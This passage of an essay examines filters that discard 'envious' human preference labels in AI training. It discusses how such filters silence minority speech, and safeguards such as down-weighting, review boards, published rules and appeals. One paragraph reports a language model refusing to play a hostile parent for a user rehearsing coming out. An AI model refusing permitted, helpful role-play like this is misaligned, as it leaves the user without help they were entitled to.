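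When developers combine everyone's choices into one score, a value that one person in eight mentions unprompted can easily be lost, and a filter that mistook it for envy would make this more likely. But the answers averaged only 40 words, so people who didn't mention fairness may still care about it. None of the respondents asked for self-respect, which Rawls considers the most important good. The categories are also rough, since two people who independently coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

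Many respondents attached conditions to their requests, such as avoiding abusive language unless a user asks for it. A preference label can't record such conditions. If a user asks for a comic speech about a friend, a rater who generally dislikes mockery might choose a mocking reply because it fits the request, and their label would be the same as that of a rater who enjoys seeing people humiliated.

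### Hostile words and minority speech

Filters for hostile text have removed a disproportionate amount of speech by and about minorities. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined a widely used collection of web pages whose makers had discarded any page containing a banned word. This filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% in white-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that methods for making models less toxic damaged their handling of African American English, and of text that mentions minorities, more than their handling of other text. The methods relied on toxicity data in which dialect and the names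 of minority groups were associated with toxicity.

Both studies concern older filters and general text, not preference labels, so their figures don't predict how many labels an envy filter would lose. But the same mechanism could apply. People often passed over by employers have more occasions to complain about who gets promoted, and a classifier trained mostly on other people's complaints may misread how this group expresses anger.

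In a more recent example, a respondent whose answer Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read described trying to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, and being frustrated when a language model refused to play the parent. The user needed to hear hostile words to prepare for them. This is one person's account, so it can't be used to estimate how often such refusals happen. But it shows that a label favoring a hostile reply can express a wish for help, and that the person who wants the hostile text may be its target.

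### Safeguards

The mildest safeguard is to reduce the weight of flagged labels instead of deleting them, using the weighted loss described earlier. In the 3% example, only 22% of flagged labels express envy, so a classifier with accurate probabilities would give each one about a 22% chance of being envious. At full correction, each label would keep 78% of its weight. This would remove the equivalent of about 2,100 legitimate labels, compared with 9,700 under deletion. But down-weighting doesn't make the classifier better at recognising motives, so the flagged envious labels would also keep 78% of their weight and most of the envy would survive.

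Weighting labels by the classifier's probabilities also fails if the classifier is confidently wrong about one kind of complaint. Its probabilities can be accurate on average and still be far too high for labels about unequal treatment. A majority vote taken after the weighting could also discard any remaining support for the minority's reply. The developer decides how strong the correction should be, and usually has no obligation to ask anyone else.

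Developers could also let the people affected review what the filter flags. Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, a set of lecture slides on learning from human preferences, recommends advisory boards that see results for each group separately and judge whether the differences are acceptable. It also suggests an automatic review when a gap between groups passes a limit, such as one group getting half the quality of another. A developer could apply the same idea to the filter's mistakes. In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly flagged 60% of legitimate labels about unequal treatment and 7.3% of the others, a ratio of about eight to one. A random sample of 400 flagged labels would be enough to estimate the overall share of mistakes to within about four percentage points, but reviewers would need more to examine each kind of complaint.

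Reviewers can't see raters' motives any better than the classifier can, but they can recognise a kind of grievance that the developer has never encountered. Choosing reviewers is difficult because colleagues whom the assistant might mock are as much affected as raters whose complaints might disappear, and the two will often want opposite things. Members of the same group also disagree with each other. Ali and colleagues found only modest agreement about toxicity among women, among men, and within each political and ethnic group they examined. If the company decides both who sits on the review board and whether it must follow the board's advice, the board may change very little.

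Publishing the exclusion rule would let regulators or researchers who took no part in the original decision check it. The Stanford slides propose recording, for each decision, which value the developer put first, which it sacrificed, who benefits and who is harmed. For an envy filter, the record should include the definition of envy, the examples used to train the classifier, and the error rates for complaints about unequal treatment. Critics could then ask why the rule covered the employee's envy but not the manager's grudge against employees who want more.

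People may fully understand a published rule and still disagree about whether it is right. Publishing the rule might also teach raters to word their explanations to pass the filter. An envious rater who knows the rule can say that she values merit, and the filter may discard the label of another rater who expresses a real complaint angrily.

Finally, developers could store the labels they remove and let people appeal the removals. According to the slides, anyone who overrides a preference should explain why, document the harm that justifies it, and provide a way to challenge the decision. Appeals might work better for a whole class of labels than for single ones. A rater paid for thousands of choices has little reason to appeal the removal of one, but a trade union might argue that a filter had removed most labels supporting workers who complained about pay. The developer could then train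 a second reward model with those labels restored. If that model gave better scores to honest complaints without also favouring mockery, the union would have a good case.

A panel from outside the team that built the filter would have to hear the appeal for it to be more than an internal reconsideration. Rawls's sincerity test could help the panel when the rater can answer further questions, but often she will have moved on to other work. The stored records also create a risk, because they attach a guess about envy to a person who never agreed to have her character judged. A successful appeal may come after assistants trained without the labels are already in use. If the filter wrongly kept the label that mocked the colleague in the promotion case, he could not appeal, because he would never learn that the label existed.
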